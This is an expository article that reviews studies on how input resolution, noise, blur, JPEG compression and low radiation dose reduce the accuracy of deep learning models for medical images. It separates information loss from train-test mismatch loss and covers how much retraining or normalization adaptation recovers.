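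Haque and colleagues then averaged the predictions of their four networks, one per input size. The combination beat each individual network on all 14 findings, with a mean AUC of 0.826. Each input size evidently adds information that the others lack, so anyone able to run both small and large inputs may not need to choose between them.

### Which findings need the detail

Breast imaging shows the effect of lesion size most directly. In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) used a public collection of mammograms to train 18 detectors, which draw a box around each suspected mass. They trained them at six image sizes from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels, changing only the resolution for each detector. The score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and counts a mass as found only if the detector's box overlaps the marked one by at least half.

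The median score rose from 0.626 at the lowest resolution to 0.660 at the highest. It rose from 0.367 to 0.441 for the smallest third of masses, by 0.007 for the middle third and by 0.032 for the largest third. Small masses remained the hardest to find at every resolution. These medians come from only 57 of the 108 combinations, because Buyukdemirci and Saritas dropped every combination that scored below 0.60 on the test images. This may well make the lower resolutions look better than they are, since the detectors that failed there are excluded. Every test image also contained a mass, so the scores don't count false alarms on healthy breasts, which make up most of those screened in a clinic.

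Calcifications, tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, are smaller still. *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification* compared two networks at eight image sizes because masses were expected to show up at low resolution and calcifications to need more. It found no benefit above 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, although memory limits made larger images very hard to use.

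The best image size for detecting lung nodules seems to be well above the usual 224 or 256 pixels. *Optimal matrix size of chest radiographs for computer-aided detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used 2,088 films with a nodule or mass and 352 normal ones from two institutions. Its networks did best at 896 pixels, according to the European Society of Radiology's summary. Network design can matter as much as pixel count, though. *CLARiTy* (2025) presents a transformer that locates findings but was trained without any boxes, and scores it on how often its box overlaps a radiologist's by at least half. For nodules, the 224-pixel version scored 0.154, while no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 0.013, including some that used 512 pixels. The 512-pixel version of CLARiTy scored 0.231.

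Findings scattered over the whole lung can also depend on fine detail. Pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by dust, often appears as many small spots. In *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis*, accuracy rose from 0.90 at 256 pixels to 0.95 at 512 with the original hospital files, but only from 0.87 to 0.89 with JPEG copies. The benefit of a larger input therefore depends partly on how the file was processed beforehand. In tuberculosis, shrinking an image may remove details of a lesion's surface and contour, according to *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*.

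Results for retinal photographs are similar, though at larger image sizes. *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading* reports the best AUC at 2,095 × 2,095 pixels in two of three grading tasks, and an equally good AUC at 1,024 pixels in the third. On one of those tasks, however, the 1,024-pixel network scored highest for agreement with the human graders.

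At 256 pixels, low resolution barely reduces accuracy for an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion. It lowers AUC by about 0.04 for nodules and a few other subtle findings, and perhaps by more for pneumothorax, particularly at an outside hospital. An average over many findings is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a site's images are good enough.

### A shrunken sharp film and a coarse film

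In all these machine-learning experiments, researchers shrank good films with software, then trained and tested the network at the same size. None used films from an old detector. The results mostly reflect information loss, together with the training problems that come with large inputs.

A coarse detector reduces accuracy only if the detail it misses would otherwise have reached the network. If an old system resolves nothing finer than 0.4 mm and a modern one resolves about 0.2 mm, downsampling to 512 pixels, or 0.68 mm per pixel, discards the finer detail of both. The input has to reach 1,024 pixels, or 0.34 mm per pixel, before the modern film shows more detail than the old one. By this estimate, an old detector whose only fault is coarseness should barely reduce the accuracy of a 224-pixel or 512-pixel network.

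A study of human readers gives some support to this. In *Spatial resolution and chest nodule detection*, Toomey, McEntee and colleagues (2010) had twelve American radiologists look for simulated nodules on 30 chest films. The radiologists saw each film at 1,500 × 1,500 pixels and also in a version with only 300 × 300 pixels of real detail, enlarged by software to the same size. The study found no significant difference between the two. The enlarged version is much more like an image from a coarse detector than an ordinary shrunken image is, because it is full-sized but lacks the detail. But 15 films with nodules are too few to rule out a modest loss, and the finding may hold only for nodules like the simulated ones.

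Four things limit what the shrinking experiments can say about old equipment:

- An old machine is seldom just coarse, and software that shrinks a good film adds no noise or blur and takes away no contrast. Averaging neighbouring pixels actually reduces noise.
- The networks trained on films of the same size as the test films. A poor-quality site that borrows a model from a clean one has no such match, so it may also suffer mismatch loss.
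- ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR took their labels from the reports of radiologists who had read the films at the hospital, before anyone shrank them for a network. At a clinic with a coarse detector, the radiologist reads the coarse film. A nodule that nobody can see there gets the label "healthy", and a network that misses it scores a correct answer. Accuracy measured on the clinic's own labels could look fine while patients with small cancers go home.
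- The highest resolution in an experiment is often the highest one available. The ChestX-ray14 films had already been cut to 1,024 pixels before their release, so Wollek and colleagues could not test anything finer.

The first and third points suggest that sites with old equipment lose more accuracy than the image-shrinking experiments imply. For any network with a small input, the pixel arithmetic suggests they lose less. The existing numbers don't show which of these matters more.

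A paired study could show whether coarse sampling is the old system's only fault. Researchers would take two chest films of each patient on the same day, one on the old system and one on a modern one, and use a CT scan, which shows small nodules far more reliably, to establish each diagnosis. They would then train networks on each kind of film at 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels and test every network on both kinds. If coarse sampling is the only fault, the two kinds of film should give nearly equal accuracy at 256 and 512 pixels but differ at 1,024, mainly for nodules and pneumothorax. If the old films do worse even at 256 pixels, something other than missing fine detail must be the cause, most likely noise, blur or poor contrast. The second film adds a small radiation dose, and the study would probably need many hundreds of patients because the expected differences are only a few hundredths of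 AUC.

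## How much accuracy noise, blur and compression cost

The image-shrinking experiments did not test noise, blur or compression. In most experiments that do, researchers train a network on good images, use software to damage copies of the test images a little more each time, and record how far accuracy falls. Because the training images stay clean, the drop in accuracy combines information loss with mismatch loss. A site with poor-quality images faces both losses when it uses a model trained on another site's clean images.

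### How each defect changes what the kernels find

The edge-detecting kernel from the opening example, with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right, shows how the defects differ. Suppose a hairline fracture appears as a step of 5 grey levels. On a clean image, the kernel's sum is 3 × 5 = 15 at that step and 0 over even bone.

Noise adds false texture. If every pixel fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of 6 levels, the kernel's six-pixel sum fluctuates with a standard deviation of √6 × 6, or about 15. Healthy bone all over the image then gives sums as large as the fracture's. Later layers can still pick out the fracture because only its sums line up, but the task is much harder.

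Blur removes edges. The four-pixel blur from the opening example would halve the fracture's sum to 7.5 without adding anything false.

JPEG compression creates false edges. It processes the image in squares of 8 × 8 pixels and at heavy settings keeps little more than each square's average brightness. If tissue brightens smoothly by 3 levels every 8 pixels horizontally, the kernel's sum is 2.25 everywhere on the original image. After heavy compression, the sum is 0 inside the squares and 9 along their vertical borders, producing faint vertical lines that don't correspond to anything in the patient.

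*Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* (Yip, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports a false positive from a network that screens for diabetic retinopathy. The network correctly cleared a healthy eye from a 350 KB photograph but marked it for referral when the photograph was compressed to 150 KB. A heatmap showed that the blocky patches had contributed to the result. Blur seems to have a subtler effect. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) shows a patch of prostate cancer that a network calls benign once the image is blurred enough. The heatmap still covers roughly the same areas, as if the features there had faded.

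### A hairline fracture under increasing damage

The scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist, and its fractures are often thin lines that doctors miss. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, tested a network for detecting these fractures on 640 X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital group, 46% of them with a fracture. Software cropped each X-ray to the scaphoid and scaled it to 240 × 240 pixels. The network was 92.0% accurate on these clean crops. The researchers then degraded the images in dozens of ways, and some of the results follow.

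| Damage | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (spread of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 pixels) | 90.3% | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| Grey noise (standard deviation of 1, 3 and 6 levels) | 91.1% | 86.9% | 77.3% |
| JPEG (compression strength 10, 50 and 90) | 91.4% | 86.9% | 76.6% |
| Contrast enhancement (setting 1, 3 and 5) | 88.8% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Whole film resized before cropping (1,400, 800 and 400 pixels wide) | 89.4% | 85.2% | 71.9% |

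A program that called every wrist healthy would be 54% accurate on this test set, so 72% is a poor result.

Similar accuracies in this table can come from different mistakes. With a blur of 2 pixels, accuracy was 76.3%. The published rates imply that the network caught 268 of the 295 fractures, one fewer than on clean images, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 125 among the 345 healthy wrists. Strong contrast enhancement (setting 4) gave a similar accuracy of 78.1% with only 6 false alarms, but the network missed 134 fractures instead of 26. Radiologists use this kind of enhancement to make films easier to read, so an adjustment meant to help them could make the network miss fractures.

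The false alarms under blur are surprising, since blur only weakens edges. Perhaps the network had learned to treat a sharp, unbroken outline as a sign of healthy bone. In the prostate study, blur mostly made the network miss cancers instead, so the type of error evidently depends on the task as well as the defect.

### Compression hides disease before it imitates it

The fracture study and the retinal study agree closely on JPEG compression. Yip and colleagues compressed 71,896 photographs of 35,948 eyes from Singapore's screening programme in four steps, from an average of 350 KB down to 150 KB. They then ran each set through a network trained on the 350 KB originals.

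| Images | Compression | Sensitivity | False alarms among healthy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaphoid X-rays | None | 91% | 7% |
| Scaphoid X-rays | Strength 70 | 82% | 10% |
| Scaphoid X-rays | Strength 90 | 91% | 36% |
| Retinal photographs | 350 KB (original) | 91% | 8% |
| Retinal photographs | 250 KB | 84% | 11% |
| Retinal photographs | 150 KB | 91% | 28% |

Moderate compression lowered sensitivity, while heavy compression restored it but caused many more false alarms. A plausible explanation is that moderate compression erases the faint signs of disease, while heavy compression adds blocks that resemble them. Only 1,373 of the Singapore eyes needed referral. At 250 KB the network missed about 100 more of them than at 350 KB. At 150 KB it missed no more than at 350 KB, but the restored sensitivity is of little use because the network wrongly referred about 9,500 healthy eyes instead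 of 2,800.

AUC fell from 0.936 at 350 KB to 0.900 at 250 KB and 0.896 at 200 KB. Reducing the file size again to 150 KB lowered AUC only to 0.891, but specificity dropped from 85% to 72%. Although the order of the scores was nearly the same, the scores had risen, which caused more false alarms at the fixed cut-off. A new cut-off would remove many of them, but the clinic would first have to recognize that it needed one.

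In the summary of their fracture study, Lin and colleagues write that JPEG can cut file size by up to 70% while the network keeps 90% accuracy, and that accuracy is above 81% after a 90% cut. The results they list are lower, at 86.1% for compression strength 70 and 76.6% for strength 90. The strength setting is not the same as the percentage of file size saved, which may explain the gap, but the listed figures are safer to rely on.

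### Does accuracy fall gradually or suddenly?

The clearest examples of accuracy holding steady under compression and then dropping suddenly come from microscope slides. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* tested three tasks with JPEG 2000, a newer method that does not cut the image into 8 × 8 squares. Two were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive results that are correct. For outlining cell nuclei in breast cancer, F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 as files shrank to 3% of their original size, then dropped to 0.3 with further compression. For finding lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, F1 barely changed until files shrank to 5%, then fell from 0.89 to 0.2. For outlining cancer in lymph nodes, the AUC slipped from 0.81 to 0.79 at 4%, then fell to 0.4. In the prostate study, F1 stayed above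 0.95 until JPEG quality went below 15, then fell abruptly. Scanners normally use a quality of about 80.

In *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, by Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021), accuracy dropped sharply only at much higher compression. The study used mammograms from 9,111 patients at a Korean cancer centre. A network trained on uncompressed images had an AUC of 0.87 on images compressed 1,000-fold, 0.84 at 5,000-fold and 0.73 at 10,000-fold. An uncompressed mammogram takes up as much as 27 MB, which 5,000-fold compression reduces to 5 or 6 KB.

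This tolerance of compression is due more to the network than to mammograms themselves. The software shrank every image to 30% of its size after compressing it, and the network had only three convolutional layers. It probably relied on coarse features, so it had little fine detail to lose. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same compression would be harmless in tasks that depend on fine detail, such as finding calcifications.

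Performance can also drop suddenly as noise increases. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) tested a network on images from a swallowable camera. Its AUC was 0.744 with light noise, 0.738 with noise two and a half times as strong, and 0.593 with noise five times as strong.

Blur fits the pattern much less well. In the fracture study, the largest single drop in accuracy, 6 points, came when the blur's spread increased from 0.5 to 1 pixel, near the mild end of the range, and accuracy levelled off at the severe end. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues likewise found that even minimal defocus reduced accuracy somewhat, and that accuracy fell steadily as defocus increased.

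*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 large models that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions about many kinds of medical image. Three radiologists set two levels of damage for each of 18 defects. Mild damage left the diagnostic features intact, and severe damage made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Accuracy fell faster between mild and severe than between clean and mild, which the paper calls a "cliff effect". The effect is modest, though. The average loss over the two levels was 3 percentage points, so even if mild damage had no effect, severe damage lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. The models also answered only about 40% of the questions correctly on clean images, and damage can't lower accuracy much where a model is already guessing.

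Whether accuracy appears to drop suddenly as compression increases depends partly on the scale used, because equal steps in JPEG setting or file size do not cause equal damage to the image. For a clinic, it matters more where the drop occurs. With slides and mammograms, it occurs at file sizes that few hospitals would choose, so ordinary compression is a fairly small problem there. In contrast, even slight blur in a film reduces accuracy.

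### Human tolerance as a guide

Hospitals usually judge their images by whether their own doctors can read them. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues tested whether this is safe for a network that finds prostate cancer in slide patches about 0.15 mm wide. They built six test sets of 120,000 patches, 50,000 of them with tumour, using only patches that the network had classified correctly. At the two lightest levels of blur, which pathologists still found tolerable, the network missed 372 (0.7%) and 2,476 (4.95%) of the 50,000 tumour patches.

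In the same study, flipping or rotating a patch, which removes no information, lowered F1 from 1 to as low as 0.976. Missing 4.95% of tumour patches with no false alarms gives an F1 of 2 × 0.9505 / 1.9505, or 0.975, so the heavier of the two tolerable blurs lowered F1 about as much as flipping or rotating did. The test sets contained only patches that the network had classified correctly, so any disturbance could only lower F1, which exaggerates small effects.

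The blur is still the greater worry because, at a somewhat stronger level, the missed tumours were mainly patches with a single cancerous gland or less, and well-differentiated cancers that look much like healthy tissue. A large tumour fills thousands of patches, so it would still be detected if some were missed, but a tiny one might be missed entirely. A pathologist reviewing only the areas that the software highlights would then never see it.

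Radiologists and networks can also respond differently to the same blur, and the type of lesion matters. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, gave 720 mammography exams to ten radiologists and to five trained copies of a network. They used eight strengths of blur and an unblurred version. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a random strength, so that memory of a sharper version could not help. That left gaps in the data, which the team filled with a statistical model:

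$$P(\text{reader } r \text{ calls exam } n \text{ malignant}) = \sigma\left(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In lesion group *g*, *b* is the general tendency to suspect cancer, and γ, the term of interest, is the effect of blur strength *s*. The term μ is how suspicious the exam looks, and ν is the reader's own tendency to suspect cancer.

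For calcifications, blur hurt both the radiologists and the network, though the radiologists' ability to separate cancers from other exams dropped at milder blur than the network's did. For soft tissue lesions such as masses, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but clearly hurt the network. When the team blurred only the areas that radiologists had marked as suspicious, the network performed almost as well as before. Blurring everything else did about as much harm as blurring the whole image. The network had apparently learned to use fine texture scattered across the breast, which radiologists ignore.

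Only 30 exams contained a malignant soft tissue lesion. With ten radiologists and nine versions, there were about 33 readings of such a cancer per version, too few to detect a modest loss. The contrast with the network is still informative, because the two groups of lesions gave different patterns and the difference disappeared when the researchers pooled them.

In other tests, human and machine limits nearly coincide. In *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, pathologists chose the smallest file with which they would feel comfortable doing each task, which was 3% of the original size for nuclei, 1% for lymph node cancer and 7% for lymphocytes. The network's accuracy began to collapse at about 5%, 4% and 5%, respectively. However, only one pathologist judged each task, and a pathologist who feels comfortable with an image may still misread it.

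Official guidance can be much stricter than a network needs. Radiological societies in Britain, Germany and Canada recommend compressing mammograms by no more than 15 to 25 times, but Jo and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy until compression was far higher. In retinal screening the guidance fits the results better. British guidelines call for files of at least 400 KB, and the Singapore network had already lost some accuracy at 250 KB, although the changes were hard to see in the photographs. A doctor's impression of image quality can therefore be too lenient about blur and too strict about compression, and it is least reliable when the network uses features that doctors do not.

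### Quality scores

Software could replace the doctor's eye with a number. The most common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares a damaged image with its original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the two images. A higher PSNR means less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels has an MSE of 25, which gives a PSNR of 34.2. Brightening every pixel by 5 levels gives the same PSNR, even though it doesn't change the edge-detecting kernel's sums. PSNR measures how much the pixels differ, regardless of whether the difference affects diagnostic features.

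The fracture study shows that accuracy can differ widely even when scores are nearly equal. SSIM, the other score here, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Damage | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 3 pixels | 34.8 | 0.87 | 72.0% |
| Grey noise, 5 levels | 34.1 | 0.84 | 81.7% |
| Coloured noise, 5 levels | 34.1 | 0.84 | 85.5% |
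| Whole film resized to 1,400 pixels wide | 34.5 | 0.88 | 89.4% |
| Contrast enhancement, setting 1 | 27.6 | 0.93 | 88.8% |

The contrast-enhanced films have by far the lowest PSNR in the table but almost the highest accuracy. Lin and colleagues estimate that, for images with a PSNR between 35 and 50, blur lowers accuracy by 5 to 12 points more than the other defects at the same PSNR.

Coloured noise does less harm than grey noise, probably because it differs across the network's three input channels, which are otherwise identical in an X-ray. Averaging the channels therefore reduces the noise's standard deviation from 5 to 5/√3, or about 2.9. Accuracy was 86.9% with grey noise of 3 levels, close to the 85.5% with coloured noise of 5. PSNR does not reflect this effect because it counts each channel separately.

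Lin and colleagues nevertheless found a strong linear relationship between both scores and accuracy. They pooled 18,560 images from 29 damaged sets, leaving out the contrast-enhanced ones, sorted them by SSIM into 25 groups of about 742, and compared each group's average score with its accuracy. But each group could mix blur, noise, compression and resizing, so the differences between defects averaged out. A hospital with one ageing detector doesn't have such a mixture, and if its films are blurred, the pooled relationship will overestimate accuracy.

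Within a single type of defect, the scores rank the damage well, and in the fracture study PSNR falls with every step of blur, noise or compression. But a hospital could not use either score on its own films, because both require comparison with a clean original, which does not exist for a patient imaged on a bad machine.

### Equal on good images, unequal on bad ones

Published accuracy can mislead a site choosing a model to borrow, because it usually comes from good images. *Look at What Matters* (2026) compares several training methods for grading diabetic retinopathy, using photographs from three collections that were not part of the training. On the original photographs, standard training and a method called EvidOrd agreed with human graders almost equally well, scoring 0.648 and 0.650 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Blur lowered the score by 0.053 with standard training and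 by 0.099 with EvidOrd. Halving the resolution lowered it by 0.059 and 0.093, and noise by 0.065 and 0.089.

A network that scores better on good images can be more vulnerable to noise. In the capsule endoscopy study, a second version of the network also received a map of likely blood, which software computed separately for each pixel. The map raised AUC from 0.751 to 0.797 on undamaged images. Under the heaviest compression, AUC was 0.798 with the map and 0.718 without it. But noise in the pixels carried over into the map. Under the strongest noise, the version with the map had an AUC of 0.492, no better than guessing, compared with 0.593 for the plain network. The map would therefore help a clinic that has to compress its images because of slow internet, but a clinic with a noisy camera would do better without it.

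### From simulated damage to real hospitals

Studies usually add simulated noise and blur at a different stage from where a poor machine would. The fracture study added them to the small crop that the network takes as input, but real noise arises in the detector, before software shrinks the image. If software reduces a film to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel averages 16 old ones, so random noise of 6 levels falls to 6/√16, or 1.5, and a blur of 4 pixels becomes about 1 pixel. In the fracture study, noise of 6 levels lowered accuracy by 15 points, while noise of 1 or 2 levels lowered it by 1 to 3.

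By this arithmetic, the experiment overstates how much accuracy a noisy detector would take from a network that reads a shrunken whole film. Its estimate is more accurate for networks that zoom in on a small bone or lesion. Averaging reduces noise only if the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, so it would not remove broad streaks or the blur from a patient who moved.

Screenshots are a common source of poor image quality in practice. In an emergency, doctors may share one because they cannot reach the original file. Lin and colleagues opened their X-rays in ordinary viewing software and captured the screen. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.3% with a 900 × 1,050 pixel capture, to 82.8% at 550 × 780, and to 78.1% with a 600-pixel-wide capture from another program. Resizing the X-rays to 1,000 and 600 pixels wide gave 86.7% and 81.7%, so lower resolution probably accounts for most of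 the loss in accuracy. Zooming in on the bone before taking the screenshot would avoid much of that loss.

Some of the evidence from Yip and colleagues comes from images that were not degraded by software. Their network detected diabetic retinopathy with an AUC of 0.918 in eyes that had an artificial lens after cataract surgery, and 0.833 in eyes with their natural lens. A cataract clouds the lens and scatters light, much as a poor camera would. However, the two groups were different people, and they did not record how cloudy the natural lenses were. Many may have been clear. If so, the loss in eyes with serious cataracts would be larger than 0.085.

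The test of incomplete coverage is cleaner because it used the same 1,403 eyes throughout. With seven photographs per eye, each showing a different part of the retina, the AUC was 0.949 and sensitivity was 90%. These fell to 0.911 and 83% with two photographs, and to 0.895 and 78% with one. A single central photograph does not show bleeding at the edge of the retina.

Differences between ordinary working cameras seem to matter less. A review of earlier work by Yip and colleagues lists one network's AUC on photographs from four makes of camera, ranging from 0.929 to 0.964. Each make was used on a different group of patients, so the figures cannot isolate the camera's effect, but they show no sign of a large loss. The scanner's effect was clearer with slides. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues scanned the same 51 patients' slides on three machines, and the network's internal features still grouped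 the patches by scanner after software had standardised the colours. The operator of one scanner had set brightness and contrast by eye, and raising either further reduced accuracy much more on that scanner's slides than on the others.

The defects that researchers simulate most often may not be the most harmful. Liu and colleagues included defects specific to medical scanners, such as the streaks in a CT scan made from too few X-ray views. The open-source general models in their test lost an average of 5.3 points to these defects, 4.3 to patient movement, 3.5 to noise, 3.1 to low resolution and blur, and 2.1 to changes in brightness and contrast. The defects ranked in the same order for the commercial models, with similar losses. All of this damage was simulated too, and the models were general-purpose, so the ranking may differ for a network built for a single diagnosis.

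Liu and colleagues also asked the models each question ten times and used the consistency of the answers as a measure of confidence. Accuracy fell as the images got worse, but confidence stayed high, so a clinic could not have used it to spot the images the models misread.

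## Whether training can recover the lost accuracy

To find out how much of the accuracy lost to noise, blur and compression is avoidable, researchers have to train a second network on degraded images and compare it with the clean-trained network on the same degraded test images.

### Three scores that split the loss

With a large training set, three scores are enough. In the formula below, the first letter stands for the training images, the second for the test images, *c* for clean and *d* for degraded:

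$$S_{cc} - S_{cd} = (S_{cc} - S_{dd}) + (S_{dd} - S_{cd})$$

The left side is the total loss. The first bracket is the information loss, and the second is the mismatch loss, which retraining removes.

Jo and colleagues trained a network on uncompressed mammograms. Its AUC was 0.87 on uncompressed images and 0.71 on images compressed 11,000-fold. A second network, trained and tested on images compressed 11,000-fold, had an AUC of 0.78. The total loss is therefore 0.16, of which 0.09 (0.87 − 0.78) is information loss and 0.07 (0.78 − 0.71) is mismatch loss, so retraining recovers a little under half. At 5,000-fold compression, the first network had an AUC of 0.84 and a retrained one 0.87, so the whole loss of 0.03 is mismatch loss, though a difference that small could be chance.

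These figures are estimates, because the third score depends on how well the second network trained. A network trained on images compressed 10,000-fold scored 0.79 on the 11,000-fold images, slightly better than the network trained at 11,000-fold compression. A better network or more data might do better, so some of the measured information loss may be a failure of training.

A small site also has few images to train on. Jo and colleagues could compress as many mammograms as they liked, so both their networks trained on more than 6,000 exams. Suppose a clinic has only 200 heavily compressed mammograms, and its local model reaches an AUC of 0.70 (an invented figure). More images of the same quality would have brought it to 0.78, so its scarcity loss is 0.08. The clinic can train alone and accept the scarcity loss, or use the network trained on clean images and accept the mismatch loss of 0.07.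 Federated training is meant to reduce both losses, but with this kind of network it could hardly raise the clinic's AUC much above 0.78.

Many studies leave out the third score. Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, trained four networks to outline lung cancer on microscope slides, using only losslessly stored images, and tested them on images compressed up to 80-fold. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the network's outline matches the pathologists' exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. At the heaviest compression, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.75 for the most robust network and to 0.55 for a transformer. The study did not retrain any network on compressed images, but both networks read the same images. Since one of them still scored 0.75, the images contain enough detail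 for that score, so about 0.20 of the 0.28 points the transformer lost cannot be due to information loss.

### Why missing detail stays missing

Suppose two small patches of bone are each two pixels by two. In the healthy one, every pixel is 100. In the other, a fine crack makes the left column 80 and the right column 120. A coarse detector that averages each patch into one pixel records 100 for both. A program that receives only this number has to give both patients the same answer, however it was trained. Sharpening software starts from the same 100, so it can only add detail typical of other patients.

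The general rule is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

$$I(x, y) \ge I(z, y)$$

Here *y* is the diagnosis, *x* the image and *z* anything computed from the image. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement for accuracy. When there are two possible diagnoses, an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of disease for every possible image, makes at least as many errors on the processed image as on the original.

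Real networks are not ideal, and here processing can help. Turgeman and Tirer studied a simple case in which each image is a list of *d* numbers scattered around the centre of its class. The classifier estimates the two centres from *N* training images per class and assigns a new image to the nearer one. Its probability of error is approximately

$$p = Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2} + 1}}\right)$$

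where *Q* is the upper tail of the bell curve and *S* measures how well separated the classes are. If the centres lie four standard deviations apart, *S* is 4. With 1,000 numbers per image and ten training images per class, the formula gives an error rate of 30%. Processing that cuts each image to 100 numbers, while keeping the direction in which the classes differ, lowers it to 10%. With 1,000 training images per class, the same processing only lowers the error rate from 3.0% to 2.3%, which is also the ideal classifier's rate.

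The processing reduces scarcity loss by removing variation that the classifier would otherwise need more images to average out. It adds no information about the diagnosis. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that a program can learn this processing from unlabelled images, which are much easier for a clinic to collect. Medical images are far more complicated than these lists of numbers, but the model may explain why a network pretrained on many other images helps most at a small site, and why restoration software might help there too.

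### How mismatch loss arises

A network can fail on a degraded image that still contains everything needed for the diagnosis. One cause is batch normalization, a step in most convolutional networks that rescales each feature before the network sets negative values to zero:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean μ and variance σ² describe the feature's typical value and spread. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, and ε again prevents division by zero. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ² from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages from the training set.

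Suppose an edge-detecting feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp films, and a real edge gives 18. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalized value is (18 − 10)/4 = 2. If a blur halves every value, the edge gives 9, and the feature's mean and standard deviation fall to 5 and 2. With the stored averages from sharp films, the edge becomes (9 − 10)/4 = −0.25, and the network sets it to zero even though the edge is still detectable. With averages taken from blurred films, it becomes (9 − 5)/2 = 2, the same as on sharp films.

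Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this repair on everyday photographs with 15 kinds of simulated damage. They replaced only the stored averages of a common network, ResNet-50, with averages from the damaged photographs. Mean accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network is about 76% accurate on clean photographs, so the new averages recovered roughly a third of the loss without labels. Combining the old averages with those from batches of eight damaged photographs gave 48.6%.

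The method suits a hospital with an ageing machine, because the defect is much the same in every image. It cannot correct defects such as noise, which changes each value by a different random amount that no common shift or rescaling can undo. The gain also disappeared in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, perhaps because those photographs were already so varied. Researchers have since built many variants for medical images, and *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes one that gradually moves the stored averages towards those of the new hospital. Some federated methods keep the normalization layers local because these averages differ between hospitals.

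Mismatch also arises when structures appear at a different size in training and in use. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues showed this with everyday photographs in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019). Standard training cuts out random parts of each photograph and enlarges them, so objects in the test photographs look on average 0.8 times as large as in training. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels was 77.0% accurate on 224-pixel test images and 78.4% accurate on 288-pixel ones, partly because the larger images brought the objects closer to their training size.

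On 64-pixel images, the same network's accuracy dropped to 29.4%. A second ResNet-50, trained at 64 pixels, reached 63.2%, so 13.8 points of the 47.6-point drop came from lost information and 33.8 from the mismatch between training and test resolution. Part of the mismatch comes from averaging the final maps, which have 7 × 7 cells for a 224-pixel image but only 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel image. An average over four cells varies much more, and the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%. The final layers had not trained on such values. Retraining only the last layers raised accuracy to 41.7%, which suggests that most of the mismatch arose in earlier layers.

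Hospital software usually scales every film to the same input size, which prevents this extreme case. Smaller differences remain if detectors cover different areas. A chest 30 cm wide spans 192 pixels of a 224-pixel input if the film is 35 cm wide, but only 156 if it is 43 cm wide. Training on both film sizes should reduce this mismatch, as it does with other visible differences.

### Retraining on degraded images

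Two studies of CT scans show how much accuracy retraining recovers at low radiation doses. In *Automated pulmonary nodule classification from low-dose CT images using ERBNet*, Ahmadyar, Kamali-Asl and colleagues (2025) simulated scans at 10% to 60% of the original dose and trained a separate network at each level to tell lung nodules from look-alikes such as blood vessels. In *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes*, Bloom, Mathai and colleagues (2025) looked for lymph nodes, which doctors measure to see whether a cancer has spread. They trained one network on 90 full-dose scans and another on the same scans plus simulated copies at five lower doses. The third score comes from this mixed training. The table splits the losses from these studies and the two earlier ones.

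| Study and degraded test images | Clean-trained, clean images | Clean-trained, degraded images | Retrained, degraded images | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues, mammograms compressed 11,000-fold (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Ahmadyar and colleagues, lung nodules at 10% dose (accuracy) | 97.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 7.0 points | 30.0 points |
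| Bloom and colleagues, lymph nodes at 5% dose (sensitivity) | 83.8% | 60.0% | 73.8% | 10.0 points | 13.8 points |
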